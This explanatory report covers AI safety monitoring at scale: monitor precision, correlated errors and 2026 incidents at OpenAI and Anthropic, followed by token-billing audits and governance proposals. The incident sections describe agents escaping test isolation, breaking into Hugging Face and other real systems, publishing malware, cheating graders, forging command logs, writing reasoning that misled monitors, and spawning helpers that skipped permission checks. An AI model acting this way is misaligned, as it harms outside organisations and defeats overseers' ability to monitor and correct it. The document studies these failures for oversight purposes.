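Research benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tries to correct for this by calculating precision as if 8% of cases were harmful, a rate based on malicious user queries. To count as informative, a monitor must miss no more than 25% of harmful cases and have a precision of at least 70%. If one item in 100,000 were harmful, a monitor that only just met both conditions would raise about 3,700 false alarms for every harmful item it caught.

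*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a good headline score can be misleading. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of the agents' runs contained an attack, it raised 12.2 false alarms for each real one. When 0.1% of runs contained an attack, only 0.4% of its alarms were real. Extending the same calculation to one attack in 100,000 runs gives about one real alarm in 25,000.

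Researchers can also allow more false alarms than a real service could handle. Pramod and colleagues let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. If every ChatGPT prompt were a transcript, that would be up to 250 million false alarms a day. A monitor that detects most attacks at that rate may detect far fewer once the operator raises the threshold to keep the number of alarms manageable.

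### Adding a second check

Suppose the company sends all 2.5 million flags through a second monitor, which detects 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps 20,250 harmful prompts and about 25,000 harmless ones. That leaves about 45,000 flags a day, with a precision of 45%. At five minutes per flag, the company would need about 470 reviewers.

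This calculation depends heavily on the two monitors' errors being independent. Together they wrongly flag only 0.1% × 1% of harmless prompts, or one in 100,000, even though the second monitor's false positive rate is ten times the first's. But they miss 19% of harmful prompts, or 4,750 a day, compared with 10% with one monitor.

The cost is modest if the errors are independent. At the earlier rate of $20 an hour for human reading, the reviewers would cost about $75,000 a day. If every prompt were the size of the example request, the $0.10 monitor that reads all the traffic would cost $1.6 million, and the requests would cost $60 million.

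In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The harmless prompts that one monitor flags include questions from nurses about overdoses, scenes from crime novels and homework about computer security, and another monitor is likely to flag the same prompts. The table shows what happens as the second monitor's false positive rate on the already flagged prompts rises, assuming it still detects 90% of the harmful ones.

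| Second monitor's false positive rate on flagged prompts | Flags left a day | Precision | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 45,000 | 45% | 470 |
| 10% | 270,000 | 7.5% | 2,800 |
| 50% | 1.27 million | 1.6% | 13,200 |
| No second monitor | 2.52 million | 0.9% | 26,300 |

Google's results suggest that a false-alarm rate of 10% is more realistic than 1%, at least for cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless security questions. If the first monitor passes on mostly questions like these, the 14% rate is the relevant one.

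Anthropic's comparison of classifiers also suggests that adding a screening stage before the main classifier saved a lot of computing without removing many false alarms. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production requests by itself. The later cascade refused 0.036%, although its main classifier judged only about a tenth of the traffic. If the two stages' errors had been independent, refusals should have fallen to roughly a tenth of the earlier rate. The cascade's main classifier was also newer, and some refusals were presumably correct, so this isn't a clean test.

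The effect of correlation on missed cases depends on how the company combines its monitors. If both monitors have to flag an item, shared misses do little extra damage, because a single miss already lets the item through. If a flag from either is enough, two independent monitors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss only 1%, while two that miss exactly the same cases would still miss 10%.

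Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on harmful requests. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When Karne held the combined false positive rate to 1%, flagging a request whenever either monitor in a pair flagged it was never better than using the best monitor alone. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for only one pair. Using all seven together was worse than using the best one.

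The monitors and the model they guarded both treated blunt wording as a sign of harm, so both were more likely to miss harmful requests that were phrased politely or indirectly. The model's refusals are therefore not a safeguard independent of the monitors. A monitor can score well on a test by catching requests the model would have refused anyway, while missing many of the harmful requests the model would answer.

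Buying monitors from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, even when they had no publicly known connection. On one test, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as monitors improve.

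It is better to combine monitors that work in different ways. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, although the researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for the test. Karne's seven monitors included probes and their errors still overlapped, so mixing designs reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

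A company can also wait until an account has been flagged several times before anyone reviews it. A harmless user who sends 100 prompts a month, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more flags that month. But false alarms aren't always independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day for work could be flagged every week. Waiting for repeated flags can also miss someone who needs only one answer to do harm.

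### What a false alarm costs

Low precision also makes human reviewers less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, whereas Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it followed 50 or more harmless requests.

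The testers were developers trying to finish a task, so trained reviewers with five minutes per case would probably do better. But a reviewer whose queue contains one real case in 112 faces the same monotony. The reviewer estimates above assume that people judge every flag correctly, which becomes less plausible as precision falls.

Many alarms can be handled without a person. When Anthropic's monitor blocks a coding agent's command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic stops the agent or hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, about a third of sessions with 100 tool calls would include at least one wrong block if the errors were independent. Most of these blocks would only require the agent to try again, but the same error rate would be too high if each alarm led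 to a closed account or a call to the police.

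## What large-scale monitoring has caught and missed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described several cases in which their models attacked outside organisations or ran for months without the usual filters. The companies learned about most of these cases late because no monitor was reading the relevant traffic. Staff also misjudged some alerts, and one model's written reasoning later misled a monitor. The volume of text was a smaller problem.

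| Case | Who noticed first | Time until the AI company knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | 9 days | Coverage, and the response to early alerts |
| Claude models attack three organisations during tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic, searching old records | About three months for the earliest | Coverage |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems, January 2026 | Anthropic, searching again | About seven months | Coverage, and an incomplete first search |
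| Contractors use Claude without biological-weapons filters, from May 2025 | Anthropic | About eleven months | Coverage |

In all four cases the company had kept transcripts, so it could work out much of what had happened afterwards.

### How much internal traffic the companies monitored

AI companies monitor the agents their own staff use as well as their customers' traffic, because those agents can reach sensitive internal systems. At Anthropic, Claude writes a "large majority" of the production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

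OpenAI has long used models to read the reasoning of its internal coding agents. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company acknowledges that this monitoring focused on coding rather than research work, such as training runs and tests of new models. Tests of hacking ability run without the filters that protect the public, so that testers can measure what a model is fully capable of. OpenAI was therefore monitoring some of its least restricted agents less closely.

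Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave the exact share of internal traffic that two monitors check after the fact, according to a security blogger's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models' output in common agent programs | Output only | 100% |
| Reasoning models' output with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
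| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor that reads both input and output sees about half of all tokens from agent programs at some point, even though it checks only a quarter of the high-impact calls. This is probably because each call includes the session's history, so one sampled call also shows the monitor what came before it. A second stage removes likely false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read.

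Whether a 0.2% sample is useful depends on how many harmful calls an agent makes. If Anthropic samples individual calls, an agent that makes 1,000 harmful calls has an 86% chance of having at least one checked, while an agent that makes ten has a 2% chance.

The monitoring doesn't cover all of Anthropic's agents, and there are simple ways to turn it off. The company left those methods out of the public version of its report. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these helpers deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

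### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Claude's filters against biological-weapons misuse didn't run on traffic from the outside contractors who provide human feedback for training. About 50,000 people with contractor access generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so staff who looked only at flags would have seen nothing unusual.

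Anthropic later ran a model over the transcripts it had kept. According to ai.rud.is, the model flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. The classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ordinary traffic flagged 0.05% of requests. At that rate, 133 million requests would produce about 66,500 flags. A gap this large suggests that the later review used a much higher threshold or covered only part of the traffic, though contractors may just have asked fewer dangerous questions.

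Anthropic reacted much faster in April 2026, when it learned that contractors had obtained a key to models including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, but the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and looked for ways to cheat on the test. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

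OpenAI had received several warnings before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Similar activity continued in June |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
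| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of a shared service that agents had overloaded | Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | By July 20 OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and begun shutting down the test |

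According to The Decoder, OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the first intrusion, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert, which was unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI might have learned this soon afterwards anyway, because Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server while investigating.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, roughly five a minute. One person could not follow them live at that rate, but a small team could review them all within days.

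A modest sample of transcripts would also have revealed the problem. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Even if there were 40,000 agents, 3% of them used the board, so a reviewer who checked 100 transcripts at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one agent that did.

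OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would help only if the team acted on the alert, and on June 27 the team investigated a real warning and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. How well these rules work will depend on the number of false alarms, and OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's false alarm rate.

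The day before OpenAI disclosed the breach, it said it had earlier caught and paused another model, a pre-release one that had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic trains models on simulated tasks, called environments, that reward success. Its monitors flagged some environments as flawed, for example because a model could earn the reward by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes mistook these flags for false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

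By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems and staff could check them. In April it stopped changing its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for various problems. Monitoring had worked better in February, when staff noticed a model learning to game its rewards and discarded three days of training.

### Searching old transcripts

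After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23. It looked at 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents involving six runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, the task was to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations instead.

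Anthropic had the transcripts but hadn't monitored these runs in real time. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that checked even hourly could have raised an alarm before they ended.

An outside system stopped part of one attack, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The registry's automated security identified the package as harmful without access to Claude's reasoning and removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it.

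Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. In one of the runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for closer reading. If the transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens, reading all of them at Fable 5.2's list price would have cost about $385 million, and reading the 1.9% about $7.4 million. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But a filter that looks for internet access can't find harm an agent does without it, such as sabotaging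 a company's own code.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. A random 1% sample would have had a 7% chance of including any of the seven. The same kind of sampling would have worked at OpenAI, where the harmful behaviour was much more common.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had far less to examine. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times between July 25 and 28, using several models and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, models took unauthorised action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to ai.rud.is. The institute reported the incident on August 4, ten days after the first run.

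### When the transcript misleads the reader

Finding the right transcript doesn't settle what a model knew or intended. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, based on the models' reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew the claim and wrote that it shouldn't have relied only on what Claude said it believed.

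To test Mythos 5's stated belief, researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit possible harm, but it mostly carried on with the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

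The same reasoning also misled Anthropic's new offline monitors. When Anthropic tested them on the incidents, they caught all but the Mythos 5 case, where the model's text led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no one was being harmed. Anthropic says monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The Mythos 5 miss supports Anthropic's choice, described earlier, to remove an agent's explanations before its Claude Code monitor judges an action. But that design isn't sufficient by itself, since the Claude Code monitor would have blocked only two of the three main incidents.

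The record of actions can be misleading too. METR found that OpenAI's agents had developed a way to make one command look like another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the logs accurately recorded the agents' text but that text misrepresented what ran. OpenAI is now adding sensors to the machines where agents' code runs, which could provide a record that doesn't depend on the agents' account.

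Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. If a company penalises a model each time its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would see an improvement in either case. Anthropic tries not to train on written reasoning for this reason, but it found that a fraction of its runs had done so by accident. It has since changed its systems to make this less likely.

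A monitor could read every token from that model and still miss a shortcut. To catch one, it would have to check the work, for example by running the model's program on new test cases to see whether the model had solved the problem or only made the known tests pass.

Written reasoning was still useful in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI reports that its models were very open in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated grader, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty of evidence. If developers stopped monitoring reasoning because it sometimes misleads, they would lose that kind of evidence. It is safer to treat a confession as strong evidence and an innocent explanation as weak evidence.

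### Limits of the published cases

These cases are good evidence that gaps in coverage can be serious, because the companies admitted embarrassing failures. They are much weaker evidence of how often monitoring fails. Most of the attacks happened during hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, so they don't show how well the companies monitor ordinary customers.

Reports on customers' misuse are similarly limited, because a company can list only the misuse it detected. Anthropic has described attackers using stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of the attackers only by comparing many requests over time, according to ai.rud.is. A rise in the number of accounts a company bans could reflect either more misuse or better monitoring.

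Claims that a new monitor would have caught an old incident also deserve caution, because the companies knew what had happened when they ran these tests. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches for such behaviour. A convincing test would use incidents that the monitor's developers hadn't seen, mixed with enough harmless traffic to measure false alarms.

METR's investigation supports the main facts of the Hugging Face breach, but it focused on the week from July 7 to July 13 and didn't examine OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. They spent about $400,000 in API credits, including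 on experiments, or roughly $300 per transcript, which is much more than it costs to find suspicious transcripts.

The absence of reports from other AI companies is weak evidence that their agents behaved better. Anthropic overlooked its own incidents for months and found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search.

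## Whether outsiders can check the counts and the logs

Customers, regulators and auditors have to trust most of the token counts that AI companies bill or publish. They can test parts of a bill by experiment, and researchers have built prototype bills that come with evidence. But for the most widely used models, the company being checked controls the model, the counting software and the records.

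### Why the count is hard to check

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so even a customer who sees the whole answer can't be sure how many tokens the model used. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens. A dishonest provider could report " Morocco" as three tokens instead of one and charge for six, and the customer would see the same words.

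Customers often receive only a summary of a model's reasoning, so they couldn't count the reasoning tokens even if they had the right tokenizer. According to *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), companies have reasons to hide the full text: competitors could train models on it, attackers could use it to get around safeguards, and it may contain private information.

Gateways, services that resell access to other companies' models, are easier to test because researchers can send the same requests to the original company. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this with ten gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. For GPT-4o, eight charged the amount implied by their published prices and reported token counts. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

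A bill can match the reported token count and still be suspicious. One of the eight gateways reported 365,097 output tokens for the test questions, compared with 201,060 from the original service. The gateway might have served a different model, made the answers longer or miscounted. At another gateway, software trained to recognise models identified only 13% of the supposed GPT-5 answers as GPT-5, compared with 97% of those from the original service.

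A provider can also count correctly but secretly make the model write more than it needs to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. They send each question twice, once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. If the provider is already padding its answers, the instruction makes less difference.

The test flagged 7 of 15 live services, though Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove intent. False alarms averaged less than 2% in their own experiments, but those used four openly available models, while the live services offered OpenAI models. All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5 models, and the test flagged none of the four that advertised the older GPT-4o mini. The newer models may respond less to the added instruction. Running the test on OpenAI's own service would help show whether that explains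 the flags.

The monthly totals that companies announce are harder to check than a single customer's bill, because an outsider would need the usage records of every customer and product.

### A statistical audit, step by step

Artola Velasco and colleagues designed an audit for providers that report more tokens than the model used. The auditor sees the prompts, the answers and the tokens the provider reports. It also needs the model's probabilities for each possible next token. Anyone can calculate these for an openly available model, but for a closed one the company would have to grant access. The audit works as follows:

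1. The auditor sends a randomly chosen prompt and receives an answer with its reported tokens.
2. It estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. To do this, it runs the model several times, allowing only tokens that reproduce the text, and gives more weight to the divisions the model is more likely to choose.
3. It subtracts this expected number from the reported number.
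4. It updates a running score, which starts at 1, and sends the next prompt.
5. If the score ever passes 20, it flags the provider.

The update in step 4 is

new score = old score × (1 + *λ* × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

where *λ* is a small number that sets how strongly each answer counts. For the Llama model in the experiments it was 0.07. If a provider added exactly one token to every answer and nothing else varied, each answer would multiply the score by 1.07, and the score would pass 20 at the 45th answer. With three extra tokens per answer, it would do so at the 16th.

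The limit of 20 keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider at or below 5%. For an honest provider, the difference in step 3 averages zero, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and stops on reaching $20. The gambler's chance of reaching $20 is at most one in 20, because a higher chance would raise the average result above $1 and the bets wouldn't be fair. The 5% maximum holds however long the audit runs, provided *λ* is small enough to keep the score from going negative.

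In tests with simulated providers, the audit never flagged an honest provider in 150 runs for each of three models. It caught dishonest ones after fewer than about 70 answers, even when they added only about one token to each, which is about 0.25% of the average response in the Chutes records. The audit also works on old bills, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when an audit begins.

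The tests used small, openly available models and no real providers. For closed models, the main obstacle is getting access to the probabilities. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act as a precedent because it lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system when other checks have proved insufficient. But that power exists to enforce the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, so a billing audit would probably need a separate legal basis.

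### How much overcharging audits can miss

Hoque and colleagues tested this audit and two others against providers that knew how the audits worked and tried to evade them. All three audits missed large overcharges.

| What the auditor relies on | Largest average overcharge missed | An honest $100 charge becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether reasoning text submitted by the provider fits the answer | 1,469% | $1,569 |
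| A prediction of reasoning length, learned from the provider's data | 247% | $347 |
| The statistical test above, with all the text visible | 51% | $151 |

The overcharge was largest where the reasoning was hidden. In each case, the auditor checked whether the provider's evidence looked plausible, and the provider could try different evidence before submitting it. The statistical test combines many answers into one score, so a low score doesn't guarantee that each count, or even the total, is right.

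Hoque and colleagues also found that the expected token counts were too high on real reasoning text, which made overcharging harder to detect. The proof that the estimate is right on average assumes that the auditor's probabilities come from the model that wrote the text, so a mismatch between those probabilities and the model's own could explain the high counts.

The experiments show what a dishonest provider could do and are not evidence that any real provider does it. Auditors can make evasion harder by keeping part of the test secret until the provider has submitted its evidence. In one of the audits, this cut the share of fabricated reasoning that passed from 73% to at most 28%.

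### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

A more reliable audit needs evidence that the provider can't make up. One source is trusted hardware, the technology behind OpenAI's Private Inference, which can prove which program it is running. If that program counts tokens, the hardware can sign a receipt for each request with a count that the provider can't change afterwards.

A signed receipt is enough to check visible text. Checking hidden reasoning requires running the model itself inside the protected hardware, because a separate counter can't verify that the model generated the text it receives. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

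A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a code that commits it to one set of model parameters. With each answer, it supplies a proof that this model produced the answer from the customer's input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters. Researchers have done this for small models, but for the largest ones the extra computation is still orders of magnitude too great for commercial use, according to Ansari.

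*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that applies these ideas to billing for AI agents. The customer signs an authorisation, and the agent program, the broker that routes requests and the provider all sign records as each call passes between them. An auditor then matches every call the provider accepted with exactly one receipt, which exposes duplicate and missing charges. Signing added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request and hardly slowed the service.

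A signature shows who reported a count but not that the count is right, so the prototype can add trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs. The provider can also commit to its evidence immediately and produce the proofs only if an auditor asks, which the auditor could do for a random sample of receipts. In a test with eight calls, deferring the proofs reduced the delay from 1.2 seconds to less than a hundredth of a second.

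None of these methods can detect a request that left no record. This hardly matters for a bill, since customers don't mind a missing charge. It is a bigger problem for a tax or a safety log, because a company could hide a request by running it on a machine outside the system.

### A tax on tokens

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI models, partly to replace the income tax governments would lose if AI displaces workers. The AI company would pay a percentage of what it charges for tokens, for example 10 cents on each dollar. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. The tax would cover only final consumption and only companies above a revenue threshold.

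An AI company that profits from overstating token counts to customers would profit from understating them to a tax office. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the cloud company that runs the model to check the count in three stages:

1. It compares the reported tokens with its own records, without access to the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that model.
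3. If that fails too, an auditor gets access to the model and the way it generates text.

They acknowledge that the methods for the first two stages don't exist yet, so every check would currently need access to the model, which companies resist because it exposes their intellectual property. Using a standard amount per request would be very inaccurate, since the median coding-agent step in *TraceLab* processed 19 times as many tokens as the average request in the Chutes records. When the same company provides both the cloud and the AI, as with Google's own models, the first stage is no longer an independent check.

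A tax set as a percentage of the price may not need verified token counts, because a tax office could work from invoices, as it does for sales taxes. Counts would matter for services that customers don't pay for by the token. About three quarters of the tokens Google reported in May 2026 fell outside its model APIs, and many of them went to free products such as search summaries, which a tax at the point of sale would miss.

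Irwin and colleagues also discuss several objections:

- AI companies might move to countries with lower taxes. Exemptions for small firms and a gradual introduction could reduce this risk.
- The United States or China could retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over Europe's taxes on digital services. A group of countries acting together would be harder to pressure.
- A tax on computing operations would be easier to audit. However, it would raise less as models became more efficient, even if they did the same work.
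- Companies could avoid the tax by running openly available models on their own machines. An international register of advanced chips might help to find them.

### Twenty ways to govern models in use

Ansari rates how ready each of twenty governance methods is, mainly from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Rating | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Token counts per request, customer identification, output filters, rate limits |
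| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from trusted hardware of which model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Cryptographic proofs of each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The survey's "deployable" rating means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. Token counts per request get this rating because all four companies supply them, even though customers can't verify them. Most methods that would let outsiders verify a provider's reports have lower ratings. The rating for trusted hardware may soon improve, since OpenAI began testing Private Inference two months after the survey appeared.

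Ansari then asks whom each method would work against, considering four roles: the developer, the operator who runs the model, the user, and someone who retrains the model. Each can have low, medium or high capability, which makes twelve cases. Of the 20 methods, 13 are adequate against a user with low capability, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one.

Seventeen of the twenty methods are rated inadequate against a highly capable operator, such as a state, because it can run the model in its own data centres, where no commercial provider counts tokens, filters answers or closes accounts. The other three are rated as offering only partial protection: trusted hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous, since an operator with its own data centre doesn't need a provider's permission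 to run more requests.

A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the twenty methods, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Their agreement was 0.74 on a standard scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It falls to 0.53 if a one-step difference counts as much as a larger one. Ansari warns against reading much into such a small sample.

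The second rater was more cautious both times, about signed tool calls and about reading a model's reasoning. Using those ratings would reduce the number of deployable methods from 15 to 13. The check didn't cover how the methods were rated against different adversaries, so the finding about states rests on one person's judgement. That finding is still convincing because a state can avoid commercial providers altogether.

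### What outside auditors can see

Customers can check the usage records for their requests against their own logs. Independent researchers sometimes see more under conditions the company sets, as METR did after the Hugging Face breach.

More outside auditors should start work soon. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

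On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should meet by then to review compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the agreement sets no date by which the auditors must finish. The December commitments also don't specify which logs the auditors may read or mention token counts. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract that gives its auditor very little access.

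With better access, an auditor could test whether a log is complete by sending 3,000 requests from ordinary-looking accounts and later asking the company for the records. If all 3,000 were there, the share of such requests missing from the log would probably be below 0.1%. This test covers only traffic that an outsider can generate. Most incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved internal tests or contractors, so an auditor would also need a list of the machines running models and the programs using them.

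### Models that no central log covers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it without sending text to the developer. The developer then has no log to give an auditor. The company running the model may still keep good records, and a bank that runs a model on its own servers might know more about its agents than one that relies on an outside provider. But an auditor would have to find and approach each operator separately.

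Independent hosting firms are the easiest of these operators to find. Fireworks alone handled about 6% of the combined volume reported for Fireworks, Google, OpenAI's APIs and China in late 2025. The share for all hosting firms could be higher, although that total leaves out ChatGPT and Claude, and including them would lower the share. These firms can log requests like any other provider. But some decentralised networks split a single request among many owners' computers, so each owner may hold only a fragment.

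Private servers are much harder to measure. The gap between China's two national totals gives a rough upper limit on their share of the country's tokens. If private servers accounted for all of the gap that growth can't explain, they would handle about 60% of those tokens. The true share is probably well below that, since the totals may also differ in what else they include.

A private operator can generate a lot of text with few machines. At the speed Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, one rack of 72 chips could generate about 1 trillion tokens a month. Four racks in constant use could therefore match 1% of the low estimate for Google, OpenAI's APIs and China, which is 400 trillion output tokens.

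There seem to be no good figures for how much text models generate on phones and laptops. If a billion devices each generated 1,000 tokens a day, the total would be 30 trillion tokens a month, or 4% to 8% of the estimated output of those large services. These numbers are only illustrative, and actual use could be far lower or higher. A register of advanced chips wouldn't cover these devices, and many of them can run a model without an internet connection.

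The share of tokens that goes unlogged is a poor guide to the share of harm that comes from unlogged use. Most people who run their own models probably do so for privacy, cost or convenience, but someone planning a crime has an extra reason to avoid a provider's monitors. That person can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. A separate filter on a hosting firm's servers would still work after retraining, but on a private machine the owner can turn it off.
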